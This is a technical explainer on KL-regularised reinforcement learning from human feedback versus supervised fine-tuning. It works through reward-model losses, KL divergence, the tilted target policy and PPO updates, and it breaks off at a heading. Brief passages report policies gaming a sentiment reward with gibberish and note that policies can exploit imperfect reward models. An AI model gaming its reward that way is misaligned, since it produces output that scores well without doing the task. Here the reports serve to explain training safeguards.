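# KL-regularised reinforcement learning of language models from a learned reward, compared with further supervised training on human labels

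## What is being trained, and what can human labels be used for?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting a language model to people's judgments of its output. In the standard form, developers fit a separate network, the reward model, to those judgments. They then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model, subtracting a penalty when it drifts from a frozen earlier copy. The penalty uses a quantity from information theory called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, hence "KL-regularised".

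A simpler alternative needs no reward model or reinforcement learning. Language models first learn by imitating text, and developers can continue this training with responses that people have written, corrected or chosen. Both methods train the same network and can use some of the same labels.

### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019). Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of these:

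π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If a model assigns the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the response has a probability of 0.01, the product of the three. This product becomes tiny for long responses, falling to about 8 × 10⁻³¹ for 100 tokens at 0.5 each. Researchers therefore add log-probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities. The three-token response has a log-probability of −4.6 nats (natural-log units), where 0 would mean certainty.

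In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. A language model already has this form. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) treated the tokens generated so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Work on RLHF more often treats the prompt as the situation and the complete response as a single action (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). One prompt and one response then form an episode, and the response does not affect which prompt comes next. The product above gives the probability of a complete response from the probabilities of its tokens, so the same network can be used under either view.

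The starting point, however, differs from that of classical reinforcement learning. An agent learning a video game usually begins with random behaviour, so it has no existing abilities to lose, whereas a language model begins with everything it learned from its original training text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) started its policy π as an exact copy of an existing model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and kept the original as a reference. The paper wrote the reference as ρ, but the usual symbol is now π_ref.

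### What people can supply

A demonstration is a response that a person writes from scratch. The policy can learn directly by imitating it, but someone has to be able to write it well.

A correction responds to something the model got wrong. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a chatbot that asked "What should I have said instead?" when its partner seemed unhappy. In a sample of 200 answers, 53% could have been used as replies unchanged. Another 24.5% had a usable reply inside a suggestion ("you could say …"), and the rest were instructions or lists of options. Corrections are messier than demonstrations, but they address mistakes the model actually makes, and they too can be used to train the policy.

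For a comparison, a person picks the best of two or more responses, typically ones the model produced. Telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, which Lambert gives as a core intuition for why this data works. However, the winner is only better than the alternatives shown, and all the responses, including the winner, may be wrong. Developers can train a reward model directly on comparisons. They can also train the language model to imitate the winner as if it were a demonstration, but this discards the information about the losers.

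A rating scores a single response, for instance from 1 to 5 or as a thumbs up or down, and can be used to train a network that predicts the score. Ziegler and colleagues preferred comparisons because people in their early experiments struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and comparisons were almost as useful in tests on synthetic tasks. Hancock and colleagues collected ratings but reduced them to two classes, counting 1 as dissatisfied and 3 to 5 as satisfied, and discarding the 2s. Some interfaces ask how strongly a labeler prefers one response to another, but developers commonly reduce these answers to a win or loss before training.

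These labels are noisy. On comparisons among four responses, members of Ziegler's team agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labelers on 38% of sentiment comparisons and 46% of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People disagree partly because one summary may be inaccurate and another repetitive, and they weigh such faults differently. OpenAI's announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), proposed asking labelers to describe a summary's problems or suggest a correction, on the grounds that these tasks are less ambiguous.

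### The loss for each kind of training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a prompt and a given response and makes the response more probable. Its loss, the number that training drives down, is the negative log-probability of the response:

L_SFT = −log π(y | x) = −[log π(y₁ | x) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

averaged over the dataset. For the three-token response above the loss is 4.6. If training lifts the last token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the loss falls to 3.2. This is the loss of the model's original training, with one common change: developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to answer questions and not to predict them.

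A comparison needs a different loss, because it contains no single target text. The reward model is usually itself a language model, with a new final layer that outputs one number, r(x,y), for a prompt and response together. To connect these numbers with people's choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that also serves to rank sports teams. It takes the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ to be

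P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = e^r(x,y₁) / (e^r(x,y₁) + e^r(x,y₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)))

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%; a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice:

L_RM = −log [1 / (1 + e^−(r(x,y_chosen) − r(x,y_rejected)))]

Suppose the reward model scores one response 1 point above another. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if the labeler chose the other. In the second case, training moves the two scores towards each other and eventually reverses their order.

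The loss depends only on the difference between scores. Scores of 5 and 4 have the same loss as scores of 1 and 0, so the data do not fix a zero point. A developer could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing the fit, since labelers only compare responses to the same prompt. Ziegler and colleagues set the scale by shifting and rescaling the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's responses. Their labelers chose among four responses, so the probability of a choice is e^r for the chosen response divided by the sum of e^r over all four. A response that scores 1 against three that score 0 then has a 48% chance of being chosen.

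The model is an approximation based on the assumption that each response has one underlying strength, which people's choices reflect with some noise. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. Lambert lists such failures among the ways measured preferences depart from theory.

### KL divergence and its two directions

The remaining ingredient is a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

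KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The KL divergence of P from Q is how much more likely P makes each outcome than Q does, measured on a log scale and averaged over outcomes drawn from P. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Take a prompt with only two possible replies, "yes" and "no". The reference gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training the policy gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. Then

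KL(π ‖ π_ref) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats

KL(π_ref ‖ π) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 nats

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, so it is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it one. The gap between the two orders grows as the policy's probabilities become more extreme. With "yes" at 0.99, KL(π ‖ π_ref) is 0.64 and KL(π_ref ‖ π) is 1.61. If the policy never produced "no", KL(π_ref ‖ π) would be infinite, but KL(π ‖ π_ref) would be only 0.69, because it averages over the policy's own replies, which would not include "no".

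KL(π ‖ π_ref) can also be the larger of the two divergences. If the reference gave "yes" a probability of only 0.01 and the policy raised it to 0.5, KL(π ‖ π_ref) would be 1.61 and KL(π_ref ‖ π) would be 0.64. Because KL(π ‖ π_ref) averages over the policy's samples, the penalty is large when the policy often produces outputs that the reference would hardly ever produce, and fairly small when the policy stops producing an output.

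The reverse KL averages over samples from the model being trained, while the forward KL averages over samples from the target or the data. Lambert explains in *Regularization* that the usual penalty in RLHF is a reverse KL to the reference model, whereas SFT amounts to minimising a forward KL from the data.

Real responses have too many possible texts to compute the sum exactly. In practice, a program samples responses from the policy and calculates the log ratio, log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), for each one. The average of these log ratios estimates the divergence. A single log ratio can be negative. In the example with 0.9 and 0.1, a sampled "yes" contributes +0.59 and a sampled "no" contributes −1.61.

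### Where the two routes came from

KL-regularised reinforcement learning began without human labels. Jaques and colleagues had trained a network on existing music to compose melodies note by note, but the melodies were aimless. They wrote rules of music theory into a reward and trained the network to follow them, with a fixed copy of the original network as the reference. Their objective was the expected reward divided by a constant c, minus KL(π ‖ π_ref). Multiplying by c gives the form in use today, with c as the coefficient β. They combined the reward with the reference because hand-written rewards are often incomplete and training on data alone had produced the aimless melodies. In earlier combinations of the two kinds of training, reinforcement learning had overwritten what the network had learned from data. Listeners rated the new melodies as significantly more pleasing than the original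 network's. On a second task, generating drug-like molecules, the method produced a higher share of valid ones.

Three years later, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the same objective to conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, this time with rewards based on how people responded. They let people chat with more than 40 dialogue models over several months and afterwards extracted rewards from the logs, such as positive sentiment in the human's replies and the length of the conversation. They argued that asking people to label performance by hand does not scale.

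In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues paid people for 5,000 four-way comparisons of text continuations in a given style and 60,000 of summaries. Christiano and colleagues had already learned a reward from comparisons in 2017, for agents that played Atari games. Ziegler's team combined that idea with a pretrained language model and the KL penalty, which they credited to Jaques. They also acknowledged the competing approach, writing that "RL is not the only way to incorporate ongoing human feedback" and pointing to Hancock's chatbot.

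That chatbot first learned from conversations between people. A small classifier, trained on 1,000 rated examples, then predicted from each human message whether the speaker was satisfied. If so, the message became a new example to imitate. If not, the bot asked what it should have said and stored the answer. The developers periodically retrained the bot on everything collected. They tested whether it could pick the real human reply out of 20 candidates. Starting from 20,000 human conversation examples, it was right 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 corrections raised this to 37.8%, and adding 60,000 imitated messages as well raised it to 39.7%. Starting from 131,000 examples, adding both sets raised accuracy only from 44.7% to 46.3%.

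It matters who wrote the target replies. When Hancock and colleagues added about 32,000 of the bot's own replies as targets, all approved by the classifier, accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7%. The classifier is a learned judge of quality, much like a reward model, but they built it to decide when to ask a person and did not train the bot to maximise its score.

The system is only a loose precedent for today's SFT. It selected replies from a stored list of 127,712 rather than generating text, so its loss scored the right reply against other candidates instead of summing over tokens. Its test also measured agreement with what one person happened to say, not with what people would prefer to read.

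### The two routes side by side

| | Through a reward model | Straight to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Typical labels | Comparisons | Demonstrations, corrections, chosen responses |
| What the labels train | The reward model | The policy |
| What the policy learns from | Its own new responses, with the reward model's scores | The labelled responses |
| What training optimises | Score minus β times the log ratio | Log-probability of the labelled response |
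| Networks needed while the policy trains | At least three: policy, reference and reward model | One |
| Early example | Ziegler and colleagues | Hancock and colleagues |

Developers usually combine the two methods. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became the standard, with SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. It then trained a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. According to Lambert, models trained with RLHF still always start with a supervised stage. The open question is how to use the next batch of labels after that stage.

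## What does the modified reward contain, and what model does it aim for?

A fitted reward model does not settle how far training should push the policy towards high scores. KL-regularised training deals with this by altering the score before the policy learns from it. For each response y that the policy generates, the learning algorithm receives the modified reward

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

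The first term is the reward model's score. The second, the log ratio multiplied by the penalty coefficient β, needs no labels.

A small example shows how the terms interact. Suppose that, for one prompt, the reference can produce only three responses:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 |
| B | 0.35 | 1 |
| C | 0.05 | 3 |

C is the best response and by far the rarest. The reference model's expected reward is 0.35 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.50.

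### The charge on a single response

Before training, the policy matches the reference, so every log ratio is zero and the modified reward equals the reward. Suppose training then moves the policy to 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. With β = 1:

| Response | Reward | Policy probability | Log ratio | Modified reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.40 | −0.41 | 0.41 |
| B | 1 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| C | 3 | 0.20 | 1.39 | 1.61 |

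C is now four times as likely as it was, and the penalty takes 1.39 off its reward. A has become less likely, so its log ratio is negative, and subtracting a negative number raises its modified reward above its reward. The penalty lowers the modified reward of responses that have become more common and raises it for those that have become rarer. The modified reward therefore changes with the policy, whereas in most reinforcement learning the reward for an action stays fixed. C's modified reward has fallen from 3 at the start to 1.61 now, although the reward model still scores it 3.

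Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, the log ratio splits into one term per token. Take a three-token response with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. If the policy gives those tokens 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the log ratios are 0, 0.69 and 0.69. Their sum is 1.39, the logarithm of 4, because the whole response has become four times more likely. Small changes per token can produce a large log ratio over a long response. If each of 100 tokens becomes 5% more likely, the response becomes about 130 times more likely and its log ratio reaches 4.9. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations usually apply the reward model's score once, at the end of the response, and spread the penalty over the tokens.

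The average log ratio over the policy's own responses is the reverse KL divergence. The average modified reward, which is the objective of training, is therefore

J(π) = expected reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

For the half-trained policy this is 1.00 − 0.17 = 0.83, against 0.50 for the reference. A real run also averages over many prompts.

The coefficient β is the minimum gain in expected reward that justifies an extra nat of divergence. That minimum is 1 point at β = 1 and 0.1 points at β = 0.1. The effect of a given β therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled rewards so that one point equalled one standard deviation over the reference model's responses, and they used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts.

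### Three purposes of the penalty

In Ziegler and colleagues' work, the KL penalty acts as an entropy bonus, keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and, in some tasks, supplies a part of the goal that the labels leave out.

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. It is zero for a policy that always gives the same response. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the negative of the penalty into two parts:

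−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = entropy of π + average of log π_ref(y) over the policy's responses

For the half-trained policy, the entropy part is 1.05 and the other part is −1.22, which add up to −0.17. The entropy part favours variety of any kind, including strings of random words. The other part favours text that has a high probability under the reference model.

Ziegler's team tested whether the entropy part would be enough on its own. They trained a policy to continue passages from novels, using a sentiment classifier's score as the reward, once with no penalty and once with only an entropy bonus. Both policies wrote gibberish, yet reached an average score of about +8, which means the classifier gave their text a 99.97% chance of being positive. The unpenalised policy answered every prompt shown with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" and the other produced variations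 on "Love this ride instantly tightly". The published samples cover only three prompts, but they suggest that the comparison with the reference is what preserves the language.

The policy needs to stay where the reward model is valid, because the reward model learns from a limited range of text. In the simplest version, all its training examples come from the reference model, so its scores for very different text are extrapolations. Experiments are needed to show how well the penalty guards against errors in those scores.

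The missing part of the goal is coherence. Labelers in the sentiment task were instructed to "choose the most positive and happy continuation", but not to check that it followed from the passage. The researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep continuations coherent and on topic, since the reference model already gave sensible continuations a much higher probability than senseless ones.

A coding error that reversed the reward in one run showed that text can be fluent without being good. Labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy learned to write nothing else, whatever the prompt. A reversed reward would usually have produced incoherent text, but the KL penalty still held the policy to natural language. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

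### Deriving the tilted target

The policy that maximises the objective has an exact formula. Fix one prompt and leave x out of the notation. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log (π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Since r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β))]

This resembles a KL divergence, except that the terms π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) do not generally add up to 1. Let Z be their sum, and divide by it to obtain a proper distribution:

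Z = Σ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Writing Zπ*(y) in place of the denominator gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on the policy, so the objective rises only when KL(π ‖ π*) falls. The objective reaches its maximum, β log Z, when that divergence is zero, which happens only when π = π*. We call π* the tilted target because it is the reference tilted towards high rewards.

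A neural network may be unable to represent π* exactly. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) concludes from the identity that, among the policies the network can represent, the one with the highest objective value has the smallest KL(π ‖ π*). Training as a whole therefore minimises divergence from the target π*, even though the penalty measures divergence from the reference.

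In the example at β = 1, the three terms of Z are 0.60 × 1 = 0.60, 0.35 × 2.72 = 0.95 and 0.05 × 20.1 = 1.00. They sum to 2.56, and dividing each by this sum gives target probabilities of 0.23, 0.37 and 0.39. The target's expected reward is 1.55 and its divergence from the reference is 0.61 nats, so its objective is 0.94, which equals log 2.56. The half-trained policy has a KL divergence of 0.11 from this target, so its objective is 0.94 − 0.11 = 0.83, as found earlier.

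Other values of β give other targets:

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from the reference | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 1.55 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 2.70 | 2.25 | 1.58 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The reward gained per nat of KL divergence falls as the policy moves away from the reference. Moving from the reference to the target at β = 2 gains 0.39 points for 0.11 nats, or 3.6 points per nat. The step from there to β = 1 gains 1.3 points per nat, and the next step to β = 0.5 gains only 0.7. At each target, the marginal gain is exactly β points per nat.

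### Why every response ends up with the same modified reward

At the β = 1 target, the log ratios of A, B and C are −0.94, 0.06 and 2.06. Subtracting them from the rewards of 0, 1 and 3 leaves 0.94 in each case. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, and Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derive this equality by using calculus to maximise the objective, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1. At the maximum, r(y) − β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] has the same value for every response. Solving for π(y) gives the tilted target again.

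Under the half-trained policy, C has a modified reward of 1.61 and A has 0.41, so moving a little probability from A to C raises the average modified reward. As C becomes more common, its log ratio grows and its modified reward falls, while A's rises. Once the two are equal, further shifts bring no gain. At the target policy, all samples have the same modified reward, so they provide no signal for further training.

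The equality also implies that the reward model's arbitrary zero point does not affect the target. Adding 5 to rewards of 0, 1 and 3 gives 5, 6 and 8, and multiplies every term of Z by the same factor, which cancels when the terms are divided by Z. The scale of the rewards does matter, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the target as halving β.

### What the target keeps from the reference

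Dividing the target probabilities of two responses removes Z:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × e^((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

The target model changes the reference model's relative odds of two responses only if their rewards differ. If the reward depends on cheerfulness but not grammar, a grammatical sentence stays much more likely than an equally cheerful ungrammatical one. The KL penalty can thus preserve coherence that labelers never judged.

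A response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, because the formula multiplies the two. *SAGE* (2026) describes this kind of training as limited to exploration within the reference's support, the set of responses it can produce. Language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so the limit is more practical than absolute. The algorithm can reinforce only the responses it samples, and a run that starts from the reference is extremely unlikely to sample a response with a probability of 10⁻³⁰.

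The target also gives bad responses some probability, for the same reason. A, the worst of the three responses, has a probability of 23% at β = 1 and almost 3% at β = 0.5. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that, as a result, making bad outputs even rarer lowers the average penalised reward once a policy is close to its penalised optimum.

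Staying near the reference does not mean that rare responses stay rare. C rises from 0.05 to 0.39 at β = 1, almost eightfold. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a lower bound on the share of the best strategy for solving a problem, and the same algebra covers single responses. If the best response has reference probability p and beats every alternative by at least Δ, its share of the target is at least

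p / [p + (1 − p) e^(−Δ/β)]

For C, p is 0.05 and Δ is 2, so the bound is 0.28 at β = 1, 0.74 at β = 0.5 and 0.99 at β = 0.25. The reward gap that a response needs to reach a given probability under the target grows only with the logarithm of its rarity under the reference. A response that the reference would give once in a million tries gets half of the target's probability if its reward exceeds every alternative's by 13.8 × β, which is 1.4 points at β = 0.1. The target can therefore be very different from the reference when the penalty is weak.

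Nobody can compute the target for real text by listing all responses, because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10¹¹³ continuations of the 24-token length used in the 2019 experiments. Ziegler and colleagues instead estimated the target's expected reward by sampling many continuations from the reference and weighting each by e^(r/β). In a test with a known reward and a small 124-million-parameter model, policies trained on two million continuations fell significantly short of the best reward available at the same KL divergence. More training closed most of the gap, but a finished run may still not reach the target the formula describes. At larger divergences, the continuations that dominate the target are too rare among the reference's samples for this estimate to be practical.

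### What happens without the penalty

With β = 0, the objective is the expected reward alone. In the example, it reaches its maximum of 3 only when the policy always gives C. Always giving C would still be optimal if B scored 2.99, because any probability on B would lower the average. At β = 1, always giving C would make the objective 3 − 3.00, or about 0, which is worse than keeping the reference policy unchanged.

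Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome "distribution collapse". A flawed reward and incomplete exploration can make it worse, but it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the algorithm explored every possible text. They link it to the repetitive and less fluent output that researchers had reported from reward-trained models in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, which the KL penalty only counteracts.

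Several answers can tie for the highest reward, as when an automatic checker gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. Without a KL penalty, a policy that always repeats one correct answer scores the same as a policy that produces all of them. Dymetman shows that a penalty of any strength breaks the tie. As β approaches 0, the target approaches the reference model with wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of correct answers unchanged.

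A network that cannot represent this target may learn a quite different distribution. Dymetman illustrates this with five answers, three of them correct. The ideal filtered distribution gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One imperfect candidate keeps nearly these proportions and is correct 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single answer and is correct 98% of the time. With these numbers, the second candidate has the higher objective once β falls below about 0.06, because its greater accuracy then outweighs its extra divergence. Lowering β moves the ideal target closer to a varied set of correct answers, but it can also move the best policy the network can represent towards repeating one of them.

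### The target as a Bayesian posterior

The formula for the tilted target has the same form as Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1, giving the posterior. Korbak and colleagues read the reference as the prior, e^(r/β) as the evidence from the reward, and the tilted target as the posterior. Training is then variational inference, a standard technique that approximates a posterior by searching a family of distributions for the one with the smallest KL divergence from it.

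A procedure without training illustrates the analogy with a posterior. Suppose we draw responses from the reference and keep each with probability e^((r − 3)/β), where 3 is the highest reward. At β = 1, we keep 5% of the As, 14% of the Bs and every C, which is about 13% of all draws. Among the kept responses, the proportions of A, B and C are 0.23, 0.37 and 0.39. This is a posterior because it is the reference's distribution conditional on a response being kept.

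Whether the reward measures the likelihood of some evidence depends on where the reward comes from. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives an example where it does, in which the reward is the log-probability that a response would receive positive feedback and β is 1. The optimum is then exactly the reference model's distribution over responses given positive feedback. For other rewards, Fan describes a generalised Bayesian update with e^(r/β) as a pseudo-likelihood.

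If a reward r is learned from comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model and its scores have not been rescaled, e^(r(C) − r(A)) gives the odds that a person prefers output C to output A. At β = 1, the target model's odds between C and A are the reference model's odds multiplied by these preference odds. At β = 0.5, the multiplier is the square of the preference odds, as though two independent judgments had each favoured C by those odds, and at β = 0.1 it is their tenth power. With a small β, the difference in reward therefore counts as much stronger evidence than one person's choice.

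### Is reinforcement learning the wrong frame?

Korbak and colleagues argue that the Bayesian view separates modelling (deciding what distribution the developers want) from inference (finding a way to sample from it), two tasks that reinforcement learning combines. For a chatbot that must never swear, the desired distribution could be the reference distribution without any responses that contain swear words. Developers could approximate it by training a policy, or sample from it directly by discarding unacceptable responses. If the chatbot disappointed them, they could ask separately whether they had chosen the wrong distribution or approximated the right one badly.

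They also argue that the penalised method works because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises reward. Reward maximisation without a KL penalty leads to collapse. Generative Distributional Control, which does not have a reinforcement learning objective, gets results comparable with penalised reinforcement learning by minimising the forward KL from a target of its own. Ordinary supervised training also minimises a forward KL.

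This conclusion is less secure than the mathematics behind it. The target differs from the reference only because of the reward, so any divergence from the target already depends on the reward. Not every reinforcement learning algorithm causes collapse, either. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* divides each reward by the probability of its outcome, so that outcomes occur in proportion to their rewards, with probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.75 for A, B and C. Defenders of Korbak's view could fairly reply that this remedy also works by specifying a distribution to match.

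Korbak and colleagues describe their proposal as preliminary and list several limits. They take the reward model as given, although reward models are imperfect proxies that a policy can exploit, and the labelers behind them disagree and may not represent the wider population. They offer little guidance on practical choices such as the value of β. They also had no explanation for Bai and colleagues' 2022 finding that expected reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. The tilted targets do follow such a curve if rewards are normally distributed over the reference model's responses, with a gain in expected reward equal to the standard deviation times √(2 KL). But these targets are the optima for different values of β, and a single training run need not pass through them.

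Korbak also posted the argument on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, where the main objection was that collapse may be desirable. One commenter argued that a model should usually give the answer that looks best given what it knows, and that the best answer is not random. If users want ten different drafts, the commenter said, the reward should include variety, and closeness to web text is a poor substitute for it. On this view, the penalty is useful because it maintains exploration and slows the policy's changes enough for the reward model to keep up. Another commenter disagreed because people may never be able to give reliable feedback on hard questions, such as whether a complex answer is true, and closeness to existing text limits the damage from bad feedback. Korbak similarly replied that a good Bayesian should not trust the reward model blindly, and that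 the prior can supply some of what the reward model lacks.

The 2022 paper partly anticipated the objection. It accepts that translation or summarisation may need only the single best output, but argues that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's most probable output is often poor.

Other replies questioned how much the frame matters. One commenter expected that if training moves the policy only a little, any method that raises reward while limiting change would work, with or without an explicit penalty. With much stronger optimisation, the reinforcement learning problem of balancing exploration against exploitation would return. Another reply discussed models that search the web or hold a conversation, where each action affects what the model sees next. Korbak accepted the distinction and said that choosing the single best action in each situation is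 arguably what one wants from a decision-maker. The disagreement is then about whether the language model should be a decision-maker or a model of text.

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* makes a related criticism of the wider family of "RL as inference" methods, arguing that they can perform poorly even on basic problems because they don't properly account for how an agent's actions affect what it will learn. This matters less when a fixed reward model scores single responses, since the policy's choices then provide no new information about people's preferences, and more when developers collect new labels on the policy's outputs during training.

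Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Interactions with other approaches*, are interested in the Bayesian result because it bears on whether a model trained with RLHF is still a predictor of text, conditioned on some fact such as "this reply is helpful", or has become some kind of agent. The result would support the first possibility if it held in practice. They doubt that it fully does, because models trained by reinforcement learning often settle on one successful way of answering and stop trying others that may be equally good. One reader of their work suggested that the penalties in use are too weak for a normal Bayesian update, and asked whether using them amounts to training on each example 50 times.

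A weak penalty can also explain narrow output. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show that common settings, such as a small β, tend to specify concentrated targets. A model that almost always gives one answer may therefore have reached its target exactly. A change in the odds between two responses with equal rewards is better evidence that the model has missed its target, because those odds are the same in the target as in the reference.

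## How is a training run carried out, and when is the penalty left out?

Training moves the policy towards the tilted target in many small updates, each using responses that the policy has just generated. Ziegler and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. Later algorithms changed parts of PPO but kept the basic loop of generating responses and using them to update the policy.

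### One iteration

In the 2019 style tasks, each batch contained 1,024 excerpts from novels for the policy to continue. One iteration runs as follows:

1. The policy generates a response to each prompt, and the program records the probability of every token in it.
2. The reward model scores each complete response.
3. The reference model reads the same responses, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each token.
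4. The program subtracts β times the log ratio at each token and adds the reward model's score at the last token.
5. It estimates an advantage for each token, meaning how much better the result was than expected at that point.
6. It adjusts the policy's parameters to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely.

The program then discards the responses and starts again with the updated policy. Ziegler and colleagues used two million continuations, in about 2,000 batches. Computing the log-probabilities takes much less time than generating the responses, because a model has to run once per token to write a response but can process a finished one in a single pass, as in Lambert's sample code.

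The expectation in step 5 comes from a value network, or critic, which uses the prompt and the response so far to predict the total modified reward still to come. *Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal definition, in which the value at each point includes the penalties on later tokens.

A PPO run holds four networks in memory: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the value network. The policy and the value network need the most space because training them also requires storing their gradients and the optimiser's running averages. Developers can save memory with LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains small add-on matrices. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, a 2026 paper on image-and-text models, the reference is the policy's base network with the add-ons switched off. The value network starts from the same base and has its own add-ons.

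### A worked update

This example uses the three-token response from the previous section, with β = 0.1 and a reward model score of 1.5. The value network's predictions are invented.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Policy probability | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Log ratio | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Score minus penalty | 0 | −0.07 | 1.43 |
| Total from this token onwards | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.43 |
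| Value network's prediction | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Advantage | 0.36 | −0.14 | 0.23 |

The second token has a negative advantage even though the response scored well. After the first token, the value network predicted a total of 1.50, but the policy obtained only 1.36.

The simplest way to calculate an advantage is to subtract the prediction from the observed total. PPO commonly uses generalised advantage estimation, which blends the observed total with the network's later predictions in proportions set by a parameter λ. At λ = 1 it gives the advantages above. At λ = 0 the network's next prediction replaces all later rewards, so the second token's advantage becomes −0.07 + 1.20 − 1.50 = −0.37. Lower values of λ make the advantages less noisy but more biased by the value network's errors.

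PPO next compares each token's new probability with its probability when the policy generated the batch. Call this ratio w and the advantage A. The algorithm maximises the average of

min[w × A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A]

where the clip function replaces any w outside the range by the nearest limit. With the usual ε of 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. The third token began at 0.2 and has a positive advantage, so raising its probability to 0.24 increases the objective from 0.23 to 0.28. Going beyond 0.24 adds nothing. For the second token, the gain stops once its probability has fallen from 0.40 to 0.32. The minimum in the formula lets training undo mistakes. If an update meant for other tokens cut the third token's probability to 0.1, the unclipped term would be the smaller one and would still push the probability back up.

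Ziegler and colleagues took four gradient steps on each batch. Every ratio equals 1 at the first step, so the clip can have an effect only from the second step.

### The clip limits a step and the penalty limits the total

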